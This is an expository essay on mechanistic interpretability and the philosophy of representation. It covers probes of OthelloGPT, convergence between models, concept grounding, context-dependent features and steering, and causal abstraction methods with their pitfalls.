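Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a token that named a square, such as A4. The model received no rules and no picture of the board, and its only task was to predict a legal next move. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93.29%. Memory alone couldn't explain this, because when they removed every game that began with one of the four possible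 opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then looked for the board in the model's activations by training probes to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than probes on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. They also changed the activations until the nonlinear probe's output showed a board with one disc flipped, and the model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. They concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a linear way.

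Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model but labelled each square *mine*, *yours* or *empty*. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels but never exceeded 75.0% with black and white.

The choice of labels mattered so much because whether the mover's discs are black or white depends on whose turn it is. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc's colour is then the product $mt$, which is 1 for black and −1 for white.

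| Player to move, $t$ | Owner of the disc, $m$ | Colour, $mt$ |
|---|---|---|
| Black, 1 | Player to move, 1 | Black, 1 |
| Black, 1 | Opponent, −1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Player to move, 1 | White, −1 |
| White, −1 | Opponent, −1 | Black, 1 |

Suppose the model represents $m$ and $t$ along two directions. A linear probe for colour would need weights such that $am + ct + b$ is positive in the first and last rows and negative in the middle two. But the expression sums to $2b$ over either pair of rows, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative. No such probe exists, although a single direction is enough for $m$. The nonlinear probe succeeded because it could do the multiplication itself. The 75% for linear probes presumably came largely from empty squares, which are empty regardless of whose turn it is.

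Nanda and colleagues tested the new labels by trying to flip discs. They added a vector in the direction for *mine* to the activations at each layer, then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. The earlier method, which needed repeated adjustments guided by the nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12. Some attention heads also attended only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which would be odd in a model that kept track of black and white.

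They found another concept that the first search had not included. A linear probe could detect which discs had changed colour on the latest move, and subtracting the probe's direction changed the model's predictions. The model also seems to have had a second, simpler way of finding moves when few squares were left, because from about the middle of the game the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board did. It still used the board late in the game, since editing the board continued to work then.

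Nanda and colleagues regard the case as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions". The first search had the right model, layers and game, but it classified discs by colour, as a spectator would. A black disc stays black until someone flips it, whereas the model represents it as alternating between *mine* and *yours* at every move, because finding the next legal move depends only on whose disc it is. The wrong labels led researchers to draw a false conclusion about the format of the representation from a fact about its content.

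A nonlinear probe isn't always a sign of the wrong labels, though. Nanda and colleagues imagine a model of physics with a neuron that holds the square of the distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Which description is better depends on what the rest of the model calculates from the neuron's value.

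OthelloGPT was one small network, but in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game, including versions of GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All of them learned the layout of the board and represented it with highly similar features. In a world as small and regular as Othello, different systems seem to learn much the same concepts.

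### How far do models agree?

Some researchers think language models are converging too, although they learn about a much messier world than Othello. According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, larger and more capable models increasingly represent the same pairs of inputs as similar, because they are all approaching an accurate model of the same reality. Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the main evidence comes from a method related to Laakso and Cottrell's. Researchers calculate how similar each pair of inputs is inside each model, then compare the results across models. Huh and colleagues found that the results matched more closely as models improved, even between language and image models.

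Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, found a similar pattern among 67 open language models. They gave each model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word, then compared how the models' vectors for thousands of objects were arranged relative to one another. Models that found the right word more than 70% of the time had similar arrangements, while those below 50% differed from the better models and from one another. The closer a model's arrangement was to that of LLaMA3-70B, one of the best at the task, the better the model did on other tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83).

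The arrangement in LLaMA3-70B also partly resembled the human one. Its similarities between words correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older kind of word vector. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Some of this agreement may be accidental. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues revisited the Platonic hypothesis in 2026 and proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental matches. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. The remaining agreement was more local and modest, and they suggest calling it "Aristotelian".

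Matching distances can also have different causes. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparisons of this kind, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis, can lead to wrong conclusions about mechanism. If every boat in a set of photographs is on blue water and every car is on grey tarmac, a system that sorts by colour and one that sorts by vehicle would put the same pictures close together. One would have to test the systems on a blue car to tell them apart.

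Landau and Keren's own objection would stand even if the convergence were perfect. It is the problem of the frog whose neural state might represent either *fly* or *fly or bee*. If every model had a state that dogs usually cause and badly lit horses sometimes cause, their agreement wouldn't show whether the response to the horses is an error. Language models also learn from much the same text, so their agreement may reflect what people tend to write rather than how things are.

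Convergence can still help a researcher find a concept. If two models arrange their concepts alike, knowing what a region means in one gives the researcher a good first guess about the matching region in the other. The guess concerns regions and distances, not dictionary items, which can differ even between two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model. It also needs testing, because the models may arrange most concepts alike but differ on the one the researcher is looking for.

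### What ties a concept to the world?

If distances can't determine what a concept is about, something else must. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the vectors of a model trained only on text can be about dogs or rainstorms, or only about patterns in words. They propose two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must carry information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because carrying that information helped the system succeed.

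Text can satisfy the first condition, because the people who write it live among dogs and rainstorms. We rely on similar chains when we learn about quarks or ancient cities from books. The second condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière mainly argue that developers train chatbots further to give accurate answers, and their accuracy depends on the world. If that training preserves a state because it helps the model give true answers about dogs, the state can be about dogs. The model doesn't need a camera for this, and a camera wouldn't be enough, since a model that receives images might learn only about patterns of pixels.

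They suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains, such as board games. OthelloGPT fits this description well, since tracking the board helped it predict legal moves. It also shows how limited a concept's connection to the world can be. Li and colleagues generated the 20 million games by computer, so no physical board or disc was involved. The model's concept of *mine* is tied to a position in an abstract game and would apply equally well to any other game with the same structure.

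One reader, commenting on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of their paper, objected that such causal histories give a machine correlations but never understanding, just as a thermometer can't understand temperature. They hold that a state can have content in a system with no mind, and they don't claim that the machine understands. Chalmers can count a thermostat among such systems for the same reason.

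A tie to the world would solve the problem of the three equidistant colours, since red things would be linked to only one of the points. It also suggests an answer to Fodor and Lepore's question about why position should matter if causes are enough. Suppose each of two systems has a state whose job is to track rocks, but only one of the systems groups rocks with animals. We can learn from the causal histories that both states are about rocks, and from the positions how each system will treat rocks, for example whether it will expect them to move. We can report both facts without deciding whether the two systems have "the same concept".

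### Concepts without a human name

Coelho Mollo and Millière end by raising the possibility that a model's concepts are partly or wholly alien. Models succeed and fail at different things from us, so training might favour distinctions that people have never needed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, agree that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. But they think the whole field depends on a conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that people can understand any method a network has learned that works on new cases.

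Chess offers a way to test this, because programs play much better than any human. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones. They kept the directions that were uncommon in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. Then they showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, together with AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards, all four chose AlphaZero's move more often in new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that people can learn some unnamed machine concepts from examples.

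In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim proposed inventing new words. They add a word to a language model's vocabulary and train only the vector for that word, using examples of the behaviour it should stand for. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. In a follow-up later that year, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to describe their new words in ordinary English, and tested each description by putting it in a prompt in place of the word. Some descriptions produced the behaviour even though people could see no connection between the two. These experiments used concepts that people already have, such as length and flattery, so they show that a new word can carry a concept into a model, which is easier than getting an unfamiliar concept out of one.

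Researchers can say a good deal about a feature without having a word for it. Suppose a researcher had found one of OthelloGPT's directions before anyone had thought of *mine* and *yours*. She could report that it is active when a certain square holds a black disc and black is about to move, or a white disc and white is about to move. She could also report that strengthening it changes the predicted moves as though the disc had changed sides, and that other models trained on the game have a similar feature. Anyone could check these claims. Together they would describe what the direction does in the model and make it fairly easy to see that "mine" is the word for it.

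Other concepts may not have such a short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. On their view, we understand a set of observations when we can replace them with something shorter that also predicts new ones. Even an accurate list of ten thousand positions where a direction is active doesn't meet that standard. If nobody can find a shorter description, researchers can still use the direction to predict and change what the model does, much as a grandmaster might learn to pick AlphaZero's move without being able to explain it.

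## Can a concept be found if its representation changes with context?

Nanda and colleagues could edit OthelloGPT's representation of the board using one fixed direction for each square at each layer. Text is less regular than a board game, and a language model may represent the same concept differently depending on context, so a researcher who finds a concept in one set of passages could miss it in another.

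### Coffee in a cup

Smolensky raised this possibility in 1988 with an example about coffee. Suppose a network represents a cup with coffee as a pattern over units that stand for small details, such as an upright container, a porcelain surface, a handle, a hot liquid, a burnt smell and a brown liquid touching porcelain. To isolate the part for coffee, we can subtract the pattern for a cup without coffee. The container, the porcelain and the handle cancel out, which leaves coffee as it is in a cup, represented by the hot liquid, the burnt smell and the brown liquid touching porcelain. Coffee in a can is dry and touches metal, and coffee on a tree is a berry, so the same subtraction would leave a different pattern in each case.

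Smolensky concluded that distributed representations have parts only in an approximate sense, not the unchanging parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded. The pattern for coffee varies with context, but its versions have a family resemblance.

For a search, a family resemblance may be enough. Suppose the first of four units stands for whatever the coffee patterns share, and the others stand for details of the cup, the can and the tree:

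$$\text{cup: } (1,2,0,0), \qquad \text{can: } (1,0,2,0), \qquad \text{tree: } (1,0,0,2).$$

Any two of these have a cosine similarity of 0.2, but each has a similarity of 0.68 with their average, which is about (1, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67). A probe along the average gives all three the same score, 2.33, so it can detect coffee in every context as long as other things score lower. The average is less suitable for editing the network's state, because adding it to a state about a coffee tree would also add some porcelain and metal. The average would be useless if the patterns in some contexts pointed the opposite way, since they would cancel the others out.

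In transformers, a word's representation routinely changes with context. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, point out that a model's vector for "game" depends on whether the preceding text is about sport or poaching. We would want two vectors here because the word has two meanings. Such a change is more surprising when a prompt arranges familiar words in a way unrelated to their meanings.

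### Words on a grid

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a random walk between horizontal and vertical neighbours and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the list of words visited, from which it had to predict the next word.

To see how the model represented each word, the researchers averaged the word's activation vectors over its recent occurrences. They then plotted the averages along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages varied most. After enough steps, the averages in a late layer formed a recognisable grid that matched the one used to generate the walk. In another test, with the words arranged on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their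 positions on the ring.

Park and colleagues measured the fit with a quantity called Dirichlet energy,

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if two words are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly, which the researchers took as a sign that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

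They also put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order. The ordinary weekday circle stayed in the first two principal components, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order. Someone who looked for the weekday circle would have found it intact, but using it to predict the next word would have given the wrong answer.

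### Does the model use the grid?

ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* gives a simpler explanation of the model's success. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so the model can succeed by copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, it can predict "bird" the next time it reaches "apple". Attention heads called previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position, and others called induction heads use it to find what followed the current word earlier. Disabling the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and disabling the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 0.30. Disabling 32 other heads chosen at random left it at about 0.85.

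The grid may be a by-product of the copying. Suppose ten words sit on a ring, with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and we add to each word's vector the average of its two neighbours' vectors. Neighbouring words now have a cosine similarity of 0.67, words two steps apart have 0.17, and words further apart have zero, so mixing neighbours is enough to make the vectors reflect the ring. The post describes the same procedure with 16 random vectors and a grid, and one round of mixing made the grid visible. In Llama, disabling the previous-token heads disrupted the grid, whereas disabling the induction heads preserved it but made the predictions much worse.

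Mixing doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since the previous-token heads are active from the start. The model may also do more than copy. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs and found that the model represented both structures at once, in perpendicular parts of its activation space. Pushing the activations from one graph towards the other shifted the predictions as expected, while control vectors of the same length did not. They conclude that the model both copies and infers the structure.

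Even a real structure may be of little use to a model outside the text that produced it. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable in a context if it affects how the model responds there, and inert otherwise. They gave four open models a walk through a grid of words, followed by examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two rows below it. On the four-by-four grid, the models applied the rule correctly about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so learning the rule was not the main difficulty. The words' vectors also matched the grid less closely in the examples than in the walk, so the new arrangement had weakened as soon as the text moved on to another task.

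*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models did much better on a similar task when the prompt included solved examples from other walks. But shuffling the walk in the question lowered accuracy only slightly, so the models may have reached some answers by elimination.

### A probe that reverses during a conversation

The grid experiments use artificial lists of words. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for similar changes in ordinary dialogue, mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, gave the model each question with both possible answers, and recorded the activation vector at the word "Yes" or "No". They then trained a linear probe $\phi$ to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and summarised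 its performance as a margin:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big].$$

Here $a_i^{+}$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^{-}$ is the other answer. A negative margin means the probe tends to get the answers backwards.

In the first test, the user announced that it was opposite day, and the model gave wrong answers to two questions. The margin for new science questions became negative. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned to detect the answer the conversation called for, which is usually the factual one. So they trained a second probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, which meant it had to rely on features common to both.

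The second probe reversed too, but only on some topics. The researchers replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious and another about chakras, in which the model eventually called itself a god. By the end of each, the probe sorted answers about the conversation's topic backwards but still sorted answers to general science questions correctly. The model's own answers changed similarly. After the chakras conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general questions.

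A different model had written these conversations, but a conversation with Gemma itself had a similar effect. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side Gemma was taking. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

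### Did the concept move?

A probe's output can reverse for at least three reasons. The model may now represent factual claims along a different direction. It may use the same direction but classify these particular claims differently. Or the probe may always have tracked something that usually accompanies factuality, rather than factuality itself.

If the probe now scores the claim that chakras can mend a broken leg as factual, researchers could ask the model for advice that depends on the claim, such as what a friend with a broken leg should do. They could then train another probe at the same point in the conversation, using many claims labelled by whether the model's advice assumes they are true. They could test this new probe at the start of the conversation.

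| Explanation | Does the advice change along with the old probe? | Does the new probe work at the start? |
|---|---|---|
| The concept moved | No | No |
| The model judges the claims differently | Yes | Yes, and it agrees with the old probe throughout |
| The old probe tracked something else | No | Yes, but it disagrees with the old probe later on |

The researchers would also have to push the activations along the new direction and check that the advice changed. Asking for advice could itself affect the result. When Lampinen and colleagues added an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies about chakras, the representations moved partway back.

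Lampinen and colleagues' existing results count against the idea that the whole representation moved. If the direction for factual answers had reversed, the probe would also have got the general science questions backwards. The swings during the argument make a change of judgement look unlikely too, since someone who reads out both parts in a play doesn't change their mind with every line. The researchers favour role-play as the explanation. If they are right, the probe may have tracked something like what the current character takes to be true. Training on opposite day would not have removed that, because a character playing opposite day still knows the right answers. But the researchers could not test what the direction does, because they measured it after the answer had appeared.

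### Why the best steering direction varies

Steering with a fixed vector works best if the feature's direction is the same in every context and language, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls universal. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma along one direction made it more likely to answer yes to questions about chakras when there was no preceding conversation, but more likely to answer no after the chakras conversation. For questions about consciousness, the same steering had similar effects with and without the conversation.

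Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain how a fixed direction can have such different effects. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability it gives to words associated with that concept. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let $r$ be a list with 1 for each associated word and 0 for every other token. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activations into changes in the scores from which the model computes $p$. A small push $v$ then changes the concept's probability by approximately

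$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv),$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation when each token counts in proportion to its probability. The first factor is how much the push affects the output at all. The third is whether it favours the concept's words over others. The second depends only on the context. If the concept's words have a total probability of $P$, it equals $\sqrt{P(1-P)}$, which is 0.5 when $P$ is one half and 0.01 when $P$ is one in ten thousand. With the other factors equal, the same push would have 50 times the effect in the first case.

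Across four models and 50 concepts, a low value of the first factor reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and a low value of the second reduced it by 95%. When the third was low, a direction could suppress the concept it was meant to promote. Shafran and Geva also calculated the direction that would best promote each concept in each of eight neutral passages. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept in different passages were nearly perpendicular. In most of the models, their average cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 even in later layers. A direction taken from one passage kept at most 40% of its alignment in another.

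The best push can vary between passages even if the concept's representation does not, because it depends on everything the later layers do with the activations, including which of the concept's words would fit the sentence. Ordinary probes, each trained once for all passages, still detected the concepts with a median accuracy of 93.8%. As in the coffee example, a single direction can be good enough for detection even if the best direction for making changes varies widely.

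### Features that depend on what came before

A standard sparse autoencoder ignores the order of the text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that its training objective amounts to assuming that the strengths $z_t$ of the dictionary items at each token are independent of those at other tokens:

$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) = \prod_{t} P(z_t).$$

In the two language models studied, the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. The activations also occupied more dimensions as the text went on, so a dictionary that allows the same number of active items everywhere may allow too few later in a passage.

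Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation vector into a part that is predictable from earlier tokens and a part that is new. In the sentence "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. The predictable part grouped the words according to this reading, whereas ordinary autoencoders grouped "old" with "man". On walks like those of Park and colleagues, the predictable part showed the graph clearly. Replacing it with the code for another word changed the model's predictions in the expected way for four of nine words, and no other code the researchers tried did this. The method builds the predictable part by averaging over earlier tokens, so that part would change smoothly through any text. The edits are better evidence, though they worked for fewer than half the words.

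Other researchers no longer assume that a feature has the same direction throughout activation space. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space into regions, each with its own small set of directions. Coffee could then have one direction in a region for passages about kitchens and another in a region for passages about farms. This leaves the question of what makes both of them directions for coffee.

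Javidnia (2026), in *Semantic Sections*, links local directions with maps that convert directions in one region into directions in an overlapping one. Carrying a direction around a loop of regions tests these links. If three maps turn it by 30, 20 and −50 degrees, it comes back unchanged and can count as one feature throughout. If they turn it by 30, 20 and 10 degrees, it comes back 60 degrees off, so the local directions don't fit together as a single feature, even though each step looked fine. Javidnia found both cases in small language models. For 14 consistent features in Gemma 2 2B, only about 20% of the 1,221 pairs of linked directions had a cosine similarity above 0.3, and none reached 0.7. A search for similar directions would have missed most of these links. But the pairs count as matches only because the maps link them. Showing that they have the same content would take separate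 evidence, such as similar effects on the model's output.

A less drastic option is to keep the directions fixed and let the context change only their strengths. In *Invariant Atoms*, Ahtesham and Zhong (2026) used pairs of sentences to learn fixed directions that responded when an edit changed a sentence's meaning but not when it changed only the wording. The directions also worked on styles of paraphrase left out of training. The method doesn't allow directions to turn, so the result doesn't show that they never turn with context, but it suggests that a fixed set can capture a good deal.

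### After further training

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a feature could keep its direction but lose its effect on the output. Lubana and colleagues applied dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to the version fine-tuned for conversation, and the predictable part cleanly separated the user's words from the assistant's. Ahtesham and Zhong also report that their directions gave a stable signature of a model after the model changed. Both results suggest that old directions can still describe the new activations. To find out whether a feature has kept its meaning, researchers would have to compare the passages that activate it and the effects of strengthening it before and after fine-tuning.

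### Which probes can researchers rely on?

Checking a probe during a long conversation requires questions with known answers on the topic under discussion. In the chakras conversation, general science questions would not have revealed the failure, because the probe still classified them correctly while it got the chakra questions backwards. A steering direction likewise needs to be tested at the point in the conversation where someone intends to use it, since success in one long conversation doesn't guarantee success in another.

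Much of what a network represents stays stable enough across contexts to find. The weekday circle persisted under a prompt that scrambled the order of the days, and the probe still classified general facts correctly throughout both of Lampinen and colleagues' long conversations. Training on varied contexts should also help. In the coffee example, the pattern from the cup alone has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the unit that all the coffee patterns share. Averaging over three contexts raises this to 0.65, and averaging over thirty, each with its own details, would raise it to 0.94. But this works only if the details vary independently of the concept. If the speaker in every training passage states only facts, adding more passages won't separate what is true from what the speaker believes.

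## How can one show that a network uses the structure found in it?

A researcher who looks for concepts in any form may find structure that the network doesn't use. A large enough classifier can sort activation vectors by almost any property of the text that produced them. If the form of a concept isn't fixed in advance, researchers need some other way to tell whether a representation was already in the network or was created by their method.

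### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. Many philosophers of cognitive science accept some version of these conditions, and Harding turns each into a test.

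Suppose a language model has to continue "The man with the children", and a probe on one layer detects whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe works on new sentences, the layer carries this information. To find out whether the model uses it, we would change the activations so that the probe becomes uncertain, without changing anything else. If the model uses the information and had given "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%, it should now give each about 50%. If it instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it would still be predicting a singular verb, so the change would not be evidence that it uses the information.

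Harding gives an example of error in BERT, an older language model from Google. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. We can edit the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations probably misrepresented the word.

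Information isn't enough to explain mistakes, as an example from Baker and colleagues shows. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image will at first reach left for an object on the right, although their visual states carry as much information about where things are as anyone else's. *Representation in large language models* (2025), however, does not include error among its criteria. It also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which a general account should avoid.

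These tests are hard because the edit must leave everything else unchanged. The same units may also carry information about the structure of the sentence, so an edit meant to remove information about grammatical number could also disrupt information about which noun is the subject. Harding suggests checking the edit with probes for other properties and comparing it with random edits of the same size, though nobody can check every property. We also don't know how the later layers extract the information, so she uses probes as stand-ins for them. She provisionally prefers the smallest linear probes that work, so her test for use depends on an assumption about the form in which the network encodes the information.

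### Swapping part of a calculation

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis about a whole calculation. Researchers write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, called a high-level model. If the program describes what the network does, changing a variable in the program should have the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding part of the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true. Each input is 1 for true or 0 for false, and there are two hidden units:

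$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2 .$$

The network outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the inputs (1, 1), 1.28 for (1, 0), 0.60 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so the output is correct for all four.

Our program stores the first input in a variable $P$ and the second in $Q$, and answers "true" if both are 1. To test whether the network has a separate $P$, we take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. In the program, copying $P$ from the source to the base makes both variables 1, so the answer should change from false to true.

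We might guess that the first hidden unit carries $P$. Its value for the source is 0.60, and the second unit's value for the base is 0.94. Together they make 1.54, which is below the threshold, so the network still answers "false" and the guess is wrong. But we can also describe the hidden layer with axes turned by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2, \qquad y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2 .$$

Apart from rounding, $y_1$ equals $x_1$ and $y_2$ equals $x_2$. If we copy $y_1$ from the source, keep $y_2$ from the base and turn the axes back, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true", as the program predicts. The same swap gives the right output for every other pair of inputs. So the network has a separate $P$, spread over two units that both also carry $Q$. We found it without assuming that a single unit or anything like a sentence would carry it.

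Even though the guess is wrong, swapping the first hidden unit gives the predicted answer for 15 of the 16 combinations of base and source, mostly because the right answer is usually "false". Only four of the combinations should change the answer, and the swap fails on one of those. An average over all swaps can therefore hide a mistake about where a variable is.

### Distributed alignment search

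In a larger network, nobody knows the right rotation beforehand. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search to learn it:

1. Write the program, and choose a layer and a number of dimensions for each variable.
2. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and save the layer's activation vectors.
3. Rotate both vectors, copy the dimensions assigned to one variable from the source to the base, and rotate back.
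4. Run the remaining layers and compare the network's answer with the program's.
5. Adjust the rotation to make the two agree more often, leaving the network's weights unchanged, and repeat with other inputs.

If $R$ is the rotation and $S$ keeps only the chosen dimensions, the third step produces

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(S R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I - S)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}\big).$$

Researchers can leave some dimensions unassigned to hold activity that *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes as irrelevant to behaviour. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. This kind of search, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where", can't reveal an algorithm that nobody has thought of, because researchers choose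 the algorithm before looking for it in the network.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a task that psychologists have used to study reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The network receives two pairs of objects and has to answer yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. The answer is yes for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but no for A, B, C, C. The program works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. In a network with 16 units per layer, the best rotation of the first layer scored 100%. Alignments with whole units scored at most 73%, and guessing gives 50%.

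They also studied a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, such as whether "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car". A variable for whether the first word implies the second also scored 100%. But when they divided its region further, they found that it consisted almost entirely of two parts, one for the identity of each word. Copying both words also copies whatever relation holds between them, so the swaps would have worked even if that layer hadn't represented the relation.

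A similar attempt to extract the first object from the equality network's variable did no better than guessing. That region of the network seems to represent *the first two objects match* without representing the objects themselves. This content can be true or false, so it is propositional in Chalmers's sense, though no part of its vehicle stands for either object.

### Any algorithm in any network

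Rotations are a narrow class of maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible map between activation vectors and variables. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, allowing all these maps makes causal abstraction trivial, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, and that at every layer some activation vector leads to each possible output.

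The assumptions are fairly mild, and they suggest how such a map can mislead. If every input has its own activation vector, a complicated enough map can identify the input and calculate the program's variables by itself. After a swap, it can output an activation vector that makes the network give the answer the program requires. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network itself may work in some other way.

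Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, a model reads "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The program's one variable records the order of the names. The researchers used a reversible neural network as the map and tested it on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The map scored 100% even on models with random weights. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the program to the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. On the equality task, the best score for a network with random weights was over 80%.

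The dilemma in the paper's title is that if we allow only linear maps, we may miss variables that a network encodes in another way, but if we allow every map, a perfect match is no evidence about the network. The nonlinear probe for disc colours in OthelloGPT was a mild case of the second problem, since it did a multiplication that the model didn't need. We therefore still need some assumption about form. It can be about how much calculation it takes to extract a variable, which is compatible with sentence-like, map-like and distributed formats.

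### A direction that works by accident

Even a linear search can find a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange, Atticus Geiger and Neel Nanda called this an interpretability illusion, and Sutter and colleagues cite their paper among the critiques of causal abstraction. Suppose one unit is 1 when a passage mentions a bridge and 0 otherwise, but later layers don't use it. A second unit is 0 on every normal input, but would make the model talk about bridges if it were active. The model detects bridges in another way.

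The two units' activations are (0, 0) for a base passage without a bridge and (1, 0) for a source passage with one. Swapping either unit alone has no effect on the output, because the later layers ignore the first unit and the second unit is 0 in both passages. But swapping the component along the diagonal between the two units changes the base activations to (0.5, 0.5). The second unit is now on, so the model responds as if the passage had mentioned a bridge. The diagonal passes the swap test because it combines a unit that carries the information with one that can affect the output.

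One check is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore. In this example, that leaves only the second unit, and the effect disappears. Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger (who worked on both papers) and colleagues replied that even good explanations can count as illusions by this standard. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions.

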